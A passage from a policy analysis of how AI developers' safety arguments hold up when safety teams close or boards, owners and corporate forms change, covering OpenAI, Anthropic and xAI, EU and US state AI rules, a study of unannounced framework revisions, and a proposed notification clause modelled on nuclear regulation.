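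The Preparedness team rated each model's risk from low to critical, before and after safeguards, in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. It sent monthly reports to OpenAI's leaders, its board, and a Safety Advisory Group with expertise from across the company. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower.

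OpenAI named Superalignment and Policy Research among the teams that would suggest safeguards and contribute to the risk ratings. Brundage led Policy Research before he led AGI Readiness. Preparedness could presumably still run its tests without either team, though with less advice.

Superalignment mattered more to the framework's strictest rule. If a model's risk was critical before safeguards, OpenAI required "dependable evidence" that the model would not begin tasks that dangerous unless explicitly told to. OpenAI did not specify who would produce this evidence or how, but Superalignment was studying almost exactly this problem. A model would reach the critical level if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in any software project without human help, so in 2024 the rule was for future models.

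| Safety claim | Superalignment's part | AGI Readiness's part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model's risk is low enough for release | Advice to the testers | Advice to the testers, if it took over this role from Policy Research |
| A future "critical" model is aligned | Probably a main source of methods | No clear part |
| OpenAI will be ready for AGI | Long-term technical research | Advice to executives and the board |

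Brundage's teams had also started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous behaviour, and led work on its first several system cards, the reports OpenAI publishes on a model's capabilities and risks. If other staff had taken over this work by October 2024, closing AGI Readiness would have had little effect on it.

### Whether OpenAI assessed the closures

OpenAI does not appear to have published an assessment of what it lost by closing either team. It did not mention Superalignment when it announced the Safety and Security Committee. In its September update, OpenAI wrote that it had reorganized its research, safety and policy teams to strengthen collaboration. A nuclear licensee's justification would have covered the risks of the change as well as the reason for it, but OpenAI's update did not discuss the risks or mention the 20% pledge. OpenAI published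 the update a month before AGI Readiness ended, so it does not cover that closure.

Any team could propose a change to the 2023 framework, with evidence for and against. The Safety Advisory Group would assess the proposal and OpenAI's leaders would decide, though the board could overrule them. No organizational event automatically started this process. OpenAI promised to repeat its evaluations if the effective computing power behind a model more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough, but it made no such promise for the loss of a team that contributed to the ratings.

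OpenAI released a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. It put the Safety Advisory Group in charge of overseeing the framework and still required safeguards during the development of any model with critical capabilities. OpenAI had called the framework a living document from the start, so the revision's timing, eleven months after Superalignment closed, is not evidence that the closure prompted it.

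OpenAI continued to do alignment research. In an update for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it described its Preparedness team, as well as safety and alignment research teams that worked on making AI systems consistently follow human intent (OpenAI, 2025). However, this description is not enough to tell whether the teams had as many experienced people or as much computing power as Superalignment was supposed to have.

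The loss of senior people is well documented. Sutskever, Leike, Schulman and Brundage all left or announced that they were leaving between May and October 2024, and Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported in August that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had gone. The evidence that any particular release became less safe is much weaker. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in the same week that Sutskever and Leike left, so it had probably finished most of that model's safety tests before it closed Superalignment. It released o1 afterwards, but the accounts by Leike, Brundage and Campbell do not link either closure to weaker testing of it.

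As at British Energy, any harm from losing experts would probably appear later, in this case when OpenAI needs ways to supervise models whose work people can't check. The reassigned researchers may also have made as much progress in their new teams.

OpenAI's internal records could settle most of these questions. Quarterly figures for the computing power it gave to alignment research, and its definition of the 20%, would show whether it was keeping the pledge. A list of both teams' projects, with the person responsible for each before and after the closures, would show which work stopped. The monthly Preparedness reports would show how much the testers had relied on either team, and whether anyone else later gave the same advice. The committee's full report to the board would show whether directors had considered the end of Superalignment. For o1, the most direct evidence would be a comparison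 of any test plan from before May 2024 with the tests OpenAI ran.

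## Changes of board, owner and corporate form at AI developers, 2023 to 2026

A new board or owner can weaken a developer's safety argument even if everyone who does safety work stays, because different people now decide what to do with their findings. Between 2023 and 2026, OpenAI replaced most of its board and then changed its corporate form, xAI became part of SpaceX, and Anthropic sold shares to the public.

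### Who can stop a release

Suppose a developer claims it will not release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous. The tests alone cannot support this claim, because somebody has to act on the results. A reviewer would need to know who can stop a release, who appoints and removes those people, what duties they owe, and who pays for the staff and computing power they rely on.

A weak answer to any of these questions can undermine the others. A committee may have full power to stop a release, but that power means little if the chief executive can replace its members the next day. Members who are safe from dismissal may still have a duty to put shareholders first. A committee without staff has to trust the managers it is supposed to oversee.

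### Consent before a reactor changes hands

Nuclear regulators check a new owner before it takes control. ONR puts the sale or merger of a licensee in Category 1. The United States has a separate rule for licence transfers, 10 CFR 50.80. Under its current text, in eCFR's *Transfer of licenses*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must consent in writing before a reactor licence is transferred, voluntarily or involuntarily, "directly or indirectly, through transfer of control of the license".

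In a direct transfer, one company sells a reactor to another, which becomes the new licence holder. In an indirect transfer, the licence holder stays the same but someone else gains control of it, for example by buying its parent company. The new owner then sets the budget for the people running the reactor, who may be the same as before.

The NRC reviews licence transfers because the Atomic Energy Act requires it to, though it acknowledges that they don't generally involve technical changes to how a plant operates. An older text of the rule, *Transfer of licenses* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the applicant to supply the same information about the new owner's identity, technical qualifications and finances as for a first licence. The NRC also checks for foreign control. According to the NRC (2016), its staff had approved majority foreign ownership only once, when US citizens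 owned most of the foreign parent's stock. Transfer reviews are routine, and the NRC has handled more than 115 applications since 1999.

The owners in Hausman's study of US reactor divestitures also needed this consent, so her finding that safety measures improved may not hold for owners nobody has vetted.

The NRC has used a looser test for some less hazardous work. Its guidance on source material (uranium and thorium) allowed the parent of two licensees to change owners without approval if the licensees kept their names and most of their operating staff. Under that test, a new owner who replaced the staff would need approval, but one who kept them and cut their budget would not.

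In the United States, AI developers do not need a licence to train or release a model, so no safety regulator can use a licence to refuse a new owner. Some state AI laws require developers to disclose their owners, but disclosure does not give a regulator the power to refuse them.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit board controlled the business. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, it could do this because it had no duty to increase profits, even though the company was worth more than $80 billion. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for Altman's return. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

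The crisis cast doubt on the claim that OpenAI's directors could overrule its managers when investors disagreed. They had the legal power, but they could not make their decision last. This is only indirect evidence about whether they could have stopped a release, because dismissing a chief executive is a much more drastic step and the board did not point to a particular dangerous model. Staff might have accepted a month's delay to one model if the directors had shown them worrying test results. Still, any later director considering such a delay would know what happened in 2023.

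No outside body had to approve the new board or check what the change meant for safety. The board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. By then OpenAI had published its first Preparedness Framework, which let the board overrule the company's leaders but did not explain why the new directors would find this power easier to use than the old ones had.

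### OpenAI's recapitalization in October 2025

The crisis also prompted OpenAI to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. OpenAI then proposed to keep the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Both attorneys general agreed not to oppose this version, and OpenAI went ahead with it in October 2025.

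The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would own only about a quarter of the business. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged that the company had changed its plan during discussions with the two states. This is good evidence that the states' review improved the proposal before it took effect. Records like this would help show whether LC 36 works.

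The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and a memorandum signed by OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025) set out the conditions. Together they answer most of what a reviewer would ask about governance:

| Question | Answer in the conditions |
| --- | --- |
| Who can stop a release? | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds |
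| Who appoints the decision-makers? | The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, which also appoints the company's directors and can remove them |
| What duties do they owe? | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests |
| Who pays? | The company must give the nonprofit the staff and other resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge |

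The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and must receive the same information as its directors. The company had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its safety and security actions. The committee had held its main powers since September 2024, and the recapitalization preserved them.

OpenAI must also tell the states about some later changes. It has to give California advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, though the memorandum sets no minimum period. The nonprofit must give at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to any of the following:

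- a change of control of the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors or materially weaken its special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

Delaware more broadly requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance".

This is closer to ONR's Category 2, where the licensee gives 20 working days' notice, than to Category 1, where it needs ONR's agreement. The California memorandum does not give the attorney general an explicit veto, but either party can take a dispute to a San Francisco court. The memorandum does not require notice if OpenAI replaces the committee's members, halves its testing staff or cuts their computing power. The attorney general might learn of such changes at the quarterly meetings that OpenAI's senior staff must be available for.

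Critics disagree about how much the conditions achieved. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because nothing showed it had ever imposed its values on the business. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, saw "silver linings" in the mission-only duty and the committee's power to halt a release.

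Weissman slightly overstates his case, since the old board did try to impose its judgement in 2023, but its failure supports his broader point. The conditions also allow most directors to sit on both boards, as long as, within a year of the change, at least two, including Kolter, serve only on the nonprofit's. If a release were profitable but risky, many of the people representing the nonprofit could also be directors of the company selling the model. California requires these directors to be trained each year on their separate duties, which seems a weak safeguard against a conflict this large.

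### Anthropic's trust and public offering

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. This legal form permits directors to balance profit against the public interest, but does not make them answerable to the public. Anthropic did not think this was enough, so it created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trustees hold a special class of shares, and the original design let them elect a gradually increasing number of directors (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

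NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees act by electing and removing directors. They can't block a model or dismiss the chief executive themselves. A safety argument that relies on the Trust therefore has to show that the trustees would learn of a problem in time, and that the directors they elect would act on it.

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Public shareholders cannot outvote the Trust, which elects four of the seven directors after the listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

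The larger change was a single new share, described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The seven co-founders hold it through a company in which each has one vote, so any four of them can decide how to use it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body" and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. If so, a safety argument can't treat the Trust as the final authority.

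Control of Anthropic will shift again when its founders leave. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share has ended. The founders will then no longer control the general vote, even without a sale or a proposed reorganization. Anthropic can plan for this, so it could name the founders' departure as a trigger for reassessment now.

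Going public also affects whether Anthropic can afford to delay a model. At the end of September, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice the $69.8 billion in purchases and leases due within a year. The offering brought in about $79 billion more. But roughly $826 billion of its commitments, which total about $895 billion, falls due after that first year, and Anthropic will need future revenue or investment to pay it. The company can probably afford a short delay to one release, but a long pause would be much harder.

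Staff incentives may also change. OpenAI's employees had equity to lose in 2023, and after a public offering, employees can see their shares change in value every day. According to thezvi, Anthropic partly offsets this by giving employees votes on some special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they pledge to charity.

On the day of the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to take as long as needed to be confident that systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He argued that the new money strengthened this resolve. That may be true, but a safety argument would need more than his word, such as a rule on who can delay a release and a record of delays.

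The offering did not require an outside safety assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, reviews what a company tells investors. The prospectus carries the standard warning that no regulator, including the SEC, has approved the shares or vouched for the document's accuracy. An amended version in November added text on AI safety, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), but even a full account of the risks would not test how the company controls them.

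### xAI's merger with SpaceX

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, before SpaceX went public in June 2026. The offering concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Musk led both companies before the merger and still leads the combined company, but the arrangements below him may have changed. If a safety argument relied on xAI's own board to hold back a model or protect a safety budget, the combined company would need to show who now does this. SpaceX could give xAI's safety staff more money than xAI could have, or make them compete for it with the rocket and satellite businesses. Neither company appears to have published an assessment of these effects. A US nuclear operator could not assume that common ownership made such changes irrelevant, since reorganizations are among the events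 that lead operators to apply for a licence transfer.

### Changes of form and changes of authority

Changes in a company's legal form are a poor guide to whether a safety argument needs checking. OpenAI's recapitalization changed its ownership and legal structure but left the same committee with the power to stop a release. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's board members left, but its corporate structure stayed the same.

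| Change | Effect on authority over safety | Outside review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's new board, 2023 | Same formal powers, mostly new people | None required |
| OpenAI's recapitalization, 2025 | Committee kept its power to halt a release | Two attorneys general, under charity law |
| Anthropic's public offering, 2026 | Trust still elects most directors; founders gained a majority of general votes | SEC, on disclosure to investors |
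| xAI's merger with SpaceX | Musk still in charge; arrangements below him unclear | No safety review made public |

The US nuclear rule would cover a takeover of a parent company, but probably not a new board under the same owner. ONR's approach would cover both, because ONR expects licensees to consider risks from changes of directors. An AI developer could combine the two by reassessing its safety argument whenever a change affects who can stop a release, who appoints those people, what duties they owe or who funds the work. A sale of a few non-voting shares would then need only a note explaining why nothing important had changed.

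A public offering should always prompt at least this initial check, since it usually brings new duties to investors and can change voting rights. California's 21-day notice list does not include public offerings, so OpenAI could sell shares to the public without giving that notice, provided the nonprofit kept control and its special rights. Delaware's broader condition might still apply.

### Whether investors and courts are enough

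A sceptic could argue that AI developers don't need another check, because shareholders can sue directors, courts enforce company charters, and the SEC can punish companies that mislead investors. Investors also have a reason to care about safety, since a disaster could make their shares worthless.

Investors sometimes notice problems early without getting managers to fix them. According to The Straits Times, shareholder activists raised concerns about children's safety for years at Meta's annual meetings, but the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Public shareholders at Anthropic would have even less chance of forcing a change that the founders and the Trust opposed.

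Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, but the harm to everyone else has no such limit, so a gamble that makes sense for shareholders may be bad for the public. Courts can decide whether directors broke their duties, or whether a charity abandoned its purpose, as Musk alleged in his failed suit against OpenAI. But they would need evidence from someone with the technical skill to judge whether a company had tested a model properly.

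The attorneys general are a partial exception, because they intervened before the change and were not acting for investors. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". She and Bonta used this position to secure written safety powers that shareholders would have had little reason to demand.

But the attorneys general had this authority because OpenAI began as a nonprofit. They had no similar basis for reviewing changes at Anthropic and xAI, which were not charities. Jennings also hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, expertise that fits a review of charitable assets and control. Neither state's published conditions mention tests of OpenAI's models or an assessment of its safety staff.

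The next time OpenAI gives notice of a change on the list that requires 21 days' notice, California's attorney general could also ask AI evaluators whether the people who test the models would keep their independence and resources after the change. The memorandum lets him hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and does not restrict them to lawyers and accountants. He would not have this opportunity if OpenAI closed the testing team, because that change is not on the list.

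## Duties to report and reassess internal changes under AI laws and company frameworks, 2024 to 2026

An AI developer could close the team that watches its released models for new kinds of misuse without changing the models. OpenAI's agreement with California does not require notice of such a change, and it covers only OpenAI. Whether a developer has to tell anyone about the change, or recheck its safety claims, therefore depends mainly on the AI laws and codes introduced since 2024 and on developers' own frameworks.

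None of the four instruments below explicitly requires action when a developer closes a safety team. Some of their duties could still apply if the closure makes a document inaccurate or weakens a safeguard.

| Instrument | Event | Duty | Deadline | Recipient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | None specified | Assign roles and sufficient resources; keep reviewing governance | None | None |
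| EU Code of Practice: framework update | The description of who manages risk is out of date | Update the framework and add a changelog | Five business days after the company confirms the update | EU AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice: framework assessment | Reasonable grounds to think the framework, or compliance with it, has been or will be materially undermined | Check that the framework is adequate and that the company follows it | No fixed period, but at least every 12 months | None, unless the framework changes |
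| EU Code of Practice: Model Report | The justification for accepting a model's risks is materially undermined | Update the report | A reasonable time, then five business days | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Material modification of the framework | Publish the new text and a justification | 30 days | The public |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York | File a statement that includes the ownership of a private company | Beforehand | Department of Financial Services |

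### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies agreed to a set of voluntary commitments, which the UK government published on 21 May as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In the sixth commitment, they promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to their safety commitments and to review their internal governance continuously. A company that kept this promise would presumably notice if a reorganization left some of its safety work without staff, but the commitment does not define "sufficient" or require the company to report a shortfall. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team the same month the commitments were published.

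### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models on the European market. A company can sign the Code of Practice to help show that it meets these duties. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text from July 2025. Zacherl was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Safety and Security chapter, which the drafters assumed would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

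Each signatory writes a framework for the whole company and a Model Report for each model. The framework must describe who is responsible for managing risk, and the company must keep this description up to date. If a reorganization moves these responsibilities, the company must therefore update the framework, explain how and why in a changelog, and give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these rules, access to the new version. This is the Code's most direct duty to report an organizational change. It works only if the description is detailed enough, because a framework that assigns monitoring to "the safety organization" stays accurate even if that organization loses half its staff.

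A reorganization can also require the company to assess its framework. The Code's examples of grounds for an assessment include safety measures that "have become or are likely to become materially less effective". Closing the monitoring team could easily fit this description, and because likely effects count, the duty could apply while the closure is still a plan. The company would check whether its processes suit the risks and whether it is following them, and prepare a remediation plan if it might fall short. However, it has to give the AI Office only the framework and any updates, so if it concludes that the text needs no change, it may not have to tell anyone about the assessment.

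In the Model Report, the company must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. If one of these conditions occurs, the company must update the report. A company could list "fewer than six qualified people monitor the model" as a condition, so that a loss of staff would require an update without any change to the Code, but it doesn't have to. Either way, the report must describe the access and resources given to the company's own evaluation teams, so the AI Office will have a record to compare with later reports.

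The Code also includes continuing duties. A company must assign responsibility for risk, which it can do by, among other things, giving oversight to a board committee and risk monitoring to an executive who doesn't also run research or products. Managers and directors must also oversee whether the people responsible for risk have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Cutting the safety budget too far could therefore breach the Code, but the cut alone does not require a notice.

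### Changes to a model and changes to its developer

The Code deals with changes to a model much more specifically than with changes to the company behind it:

| Situation | If the model changes | If only the organization changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What counts as a reason to update the Model Report | Further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use are all listed examples | The company has to judge whether the change undermines its justification |
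| When the update must be finished | Before a deliberate change reaches the market | Within a reasonable time after the company becomes aware of the problem |
| Whether a six-monthly update is due | Yes, for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools are unchanged |

Under the exception to the six-monthly update, a company that closed its testing team in January and kept selling the same model could skip the next report unless it decided that the closure had undermined its earlier justification. The managers making that decision might be the ones who had approved the closure.

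Organizational triggers need to be at least as specific as model triggers, because outsiders are less likely to notice when a company misjudges whether one has been met. Users and outside researchers can often tell that a model has changed, but they usually can't tell that its monitoring team has shrunk from ten people to four. The drafters still had good reasons to concentrate on models. A new tool can make a model more dangerous overnight, while the loss of a team often takes months to matter, and requiring a new report on an unchanged model could waste effort.

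### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts its main duties on developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a frontier safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. The developer must also describe its internal governance and any criteria that would trigger an update to the framework. It chooses these criteria, so it could include the closure of a safety team but does not have to.

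If the developer makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), but it defines a framework as "technical and organizational protocols", so a change to the organizational protocols could be material.

The 30-day duty still concerns the document, not the organization. If a framework names the team that monitors released models and that team closes, the developer has to amend the framework to remain in compliance with it. Otherwise, the developer also risks making a misleading statement about its compliance, which the law prohibits. If the framework states only that the developer "monitors its models", the closure might not require an amendment. SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to leave teams and staffing figures out of their frameworks.

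The public might also not learn of the closure for about 13 months. A developer that closed the team the day after its yearly review of the framework might not review it again for 12 months, and would then have 30 days to publish any change. ONR, by contrast, normally gets at least 20 working days' notice before a significant cut to a safety team.

Employees could report the problem sooner. SB 53 protects employees who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But an employee who sees a team close may know only that nobody has taken over its work, which is hard to describe as a specific danger. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill removed whistleblower protection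 for contractors and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. A summary might show that oversight staff had left, but their departure does not require the developer to do a new assessment.

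New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports the act requires as identical to California's. The act therefore probably has the same gap as California's law for organizational changes that leave the framework's text accurate.

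According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, New York also requires large developers to file a statement with the Department of Financial Services that covers ownership if the company is privately or closely held. A developer that goes public may no longer have to include this information. The statement would show who owns a private developer but not who can delay a release or how many people test its models.

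Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives the department broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department might be able to use these powers to require developers to report organizational changes, depending on how it and the courts interpret them.

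### What developers' own frameworks require

Since so much depends on the text of developers' frameworks, it matters what they promise and how often they change. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the frameworks of twelve developers. The latest versions from five of them, as of September 2026, were:

| Developer | Latest framework | Developer's account of its latest revision | A revision that affected reassessment, release or outside checks |
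| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Marked-up text | Regular Risk Reports replaced a trigger based on computing power (version 3.0) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | List of 12 items | A promise to enable outside research and government access became discretionary |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | List of items | A threshold for AI-accelerated research lost its numerical example (version 3.0) |
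| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | List of items | "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models |
| xAI | Frontier AI framework, June 2026 | None | A numerical limit on the model's dishonesty became a general test of acceptable risk |

The reassessment triggers that Zhu quotes from these and other developers concern the model's performance, its training or the calendar, and none concerns the loss of staff or authority.

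Some frameworks name the people or bodies responsible for safety. Earlier versions of Anthropic's framework gave decisions to a Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI's current framework puts its Safety Advisory Group in charge of overseeing the framework. Zhu also found that one framework, apparently Google DeepMind's, had replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function". A company can defend this change as a way to avoid rewriting the document whenever a committee is renamed, but it would also let the company abolish a council without making the framework inaccurate. Another change, apparently to the same framework, replaced a promise that the safety case "will be updated" with a statement that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

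Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the timing with regulatory obligations. This is only one company, but the change suggests that a legal minimum can replace a stricter voluntary standard.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, was its largest revision. Under the previous version, Anthropic would pause training if a model reached certain capabilities before the required security was in place. Under version 3.0, it promises a delay only if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also removed a commitment to delete a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) in certain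 security situations, and moved its security audit commitments to a separate compliance document. It did not connect these two changes in its account of the revision.

The change to Anthropic's reassessment trigger is harder to judge. The old policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and in drawing out the model's abilities. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at any time, including after a reorganization. In version 3.0, Anthropic instead promised Risk Reports every three to six months.

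A fixed schedule has an advantage over a model-based trigger for organizational changes, because the next report is due even if the model stays the same. If Anthropic closed a team, it would have to recheck its claims within six months. How useful the recheck is depends on whether the report examines who now does the team's work.

### Unannounced changes to frameworks

Zhu tested how well developers explain their revisions. The collection contains nine related documents and 43 framework files, including replacements that developers uploaded without a new version number. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracing each commitment from the old text to the new one and noting any additions.

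A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer discloses or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted, but rewording a sentence without changing its strength did not. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone reading only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

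Developers gave an account of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight contained 392 material changes, of which the developers clearly identified 140. They mentioned only the general subject of another 134. For example, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions but not that it had dropped the example "2x" from one of them. Developers did not mention the remaining 118. Zhu's main figure, that 64% of changes were "silent", combines the last two groups. The other four pairs were all xAI's, and xAI had published no account of any of them.

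By the stricter count, 78% of the 67 changes to governance commitments were silent, the highest rate of the nine categories, and 36% did not appear in the accounts at all. Zhu draws no conclusion from differences between categories, and the confidence interval for governance, 66% to 86%, overlaps with most of the others. Still, developers do not appear to be especially good at explaining the part of a framework that describes who is responsible for safety.

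Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened, removed or relocated them. By the stricter count, 70% of these 230 changes were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. If only complete omissions count as silent, the shares are nearly equal (33% and 30%). So developers were about as likely to mention the subject of a commitment when they weakened it as when they strengthened it, but they were less likely to make the weakening clear.

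Anthropic's explanation of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but clearly identified only 28 of 86 material changes. When Anthropic later updated version 3.0 to 3.1, its written summaries clearly identified three of the five material changes, while its marked-up copy showed all five.

The study has important limits. Zhu wrote the coding rules, and no other person coded the texts independently. A version of Anthropic's Claude helped with the first round of coding and then repeated it as a check, while two other Claude models coded only a sample of 50 commitments. After Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes omitted completely fell from 53% to 30%, while the stricter rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The figure for complete omissions therefore depends heavily on what counts as mentioning a subject. Zhu also had no comparable figures from other industries and does not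 claim that developers hid changes deliberately.

The silent rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five after it, too few revisions to show whether the law had any effect. Zhu thinks the law requires the wrong thing, because a justification gives the reasons for a change without listing what changed. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. This would help outsiders follow changes to the text, but a developer can close a team without editing its framework.

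### Whether there is anything to reopen

A developer might object that the nuclear comparison fails because no regulator has licensed its models or accepted a safety case for them, so there is no approval for a reorganization to put in doubt.

The objection is correct that a regulator cannot suspend a release approval it never gave, and none of the four instruments gives anyone a power like ONR's to halt a reorganization. But developers do make safety arguments that others rely on. Under the EU Code, they give the AI Office a detailed justification for each model and list the conditions under which it would fail. In California, they publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. If the people behind these claims leave, the developer can check whether the claims are still true and correct any that are not, as companies routinely do with statements that never needed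 a licence.

A duty to report and reassess would therefore be weaker than LC 36, but it would still have something to act on. It would mainly stop governments and customers from relying on an outdated claim.

### Confidentiality and a possible notification clause

Developers could also object that personnel matters are confidential. Employees may legitimately want to keep their reasons for leaving private, and a public notice that nobody was monitoring a model at night could help attackers. Both problems are manageable. A regulator needs to know about the work and whether there are people able to do it, but doesn't need details about particular employees. SB 53 already lets developers redact published documents for reasons such as trade secrets and cybersecurity, provided they explain the redaction and keep the full version for five years. The EU's AI Act protects the confidentiality of information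 developers send to the AI Office.

A clause that covers functions without naming individuals could read:

> This clause covers every function on which the developer's risk assessments rely, such as testing models, monitoring them after release and responding to incidents. The developer must notify the regulator at least 20 working days before it ends, merges, outsources or automates such a function, or moves the authority to delay or withdraw a model. It must give the same notice before the function's qualified staff hours or computing power fall by a quarter or more from their highest level in the previous 12 months. If a change is unplanned, the developer must notify the regulator within five working days. The notice must give the function's capacity before and after the change, the safety claims that rely on it, whether each claim still holds, and the interim arrangements. It must not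 name individuals or explain why anyone left.

The 20 days match ONR's notice period for significant changes, while the other figures are illustrative. Measuring cuts against the highest level in the past year makes it harder to avoid the clause by splitting a large cut into smaller ones, since four small cuts in that time count as one large one. Requiring developers to state capacity before and after the change prevents the vague descriptions that Zhu found. Because the clause applies to the work itself, a developer could not avoid it by keeping its framework vague.

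A hypothetical notice about the monitoring team might read: "From 1 March, product security will monitor released models. Qualified staff time will fall from 400 to 250 hours a week. Our claim that we detect new attacks within seven days depends on this monitoring. We will treat that claim as unsupported until the new team passes a drill." This gives the regulator the information it needs without revealing who left, who was dismissed or what anyone earned.

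If one person performs a whole function, colleagues and perhaps journalists could work out who had left even if the notice gave only a role. The regulator should therefore keep the full notice confidential and publish, at most, the safety claims under review.

The regulator would also need staff who can judge the notices. When the EU published its Code in July 2025, the safety chapter's drafters thought the AI Office had made a good start on hiring but needed many more technical experts. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

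## A minimum set of safety roles and resources for an AI developer

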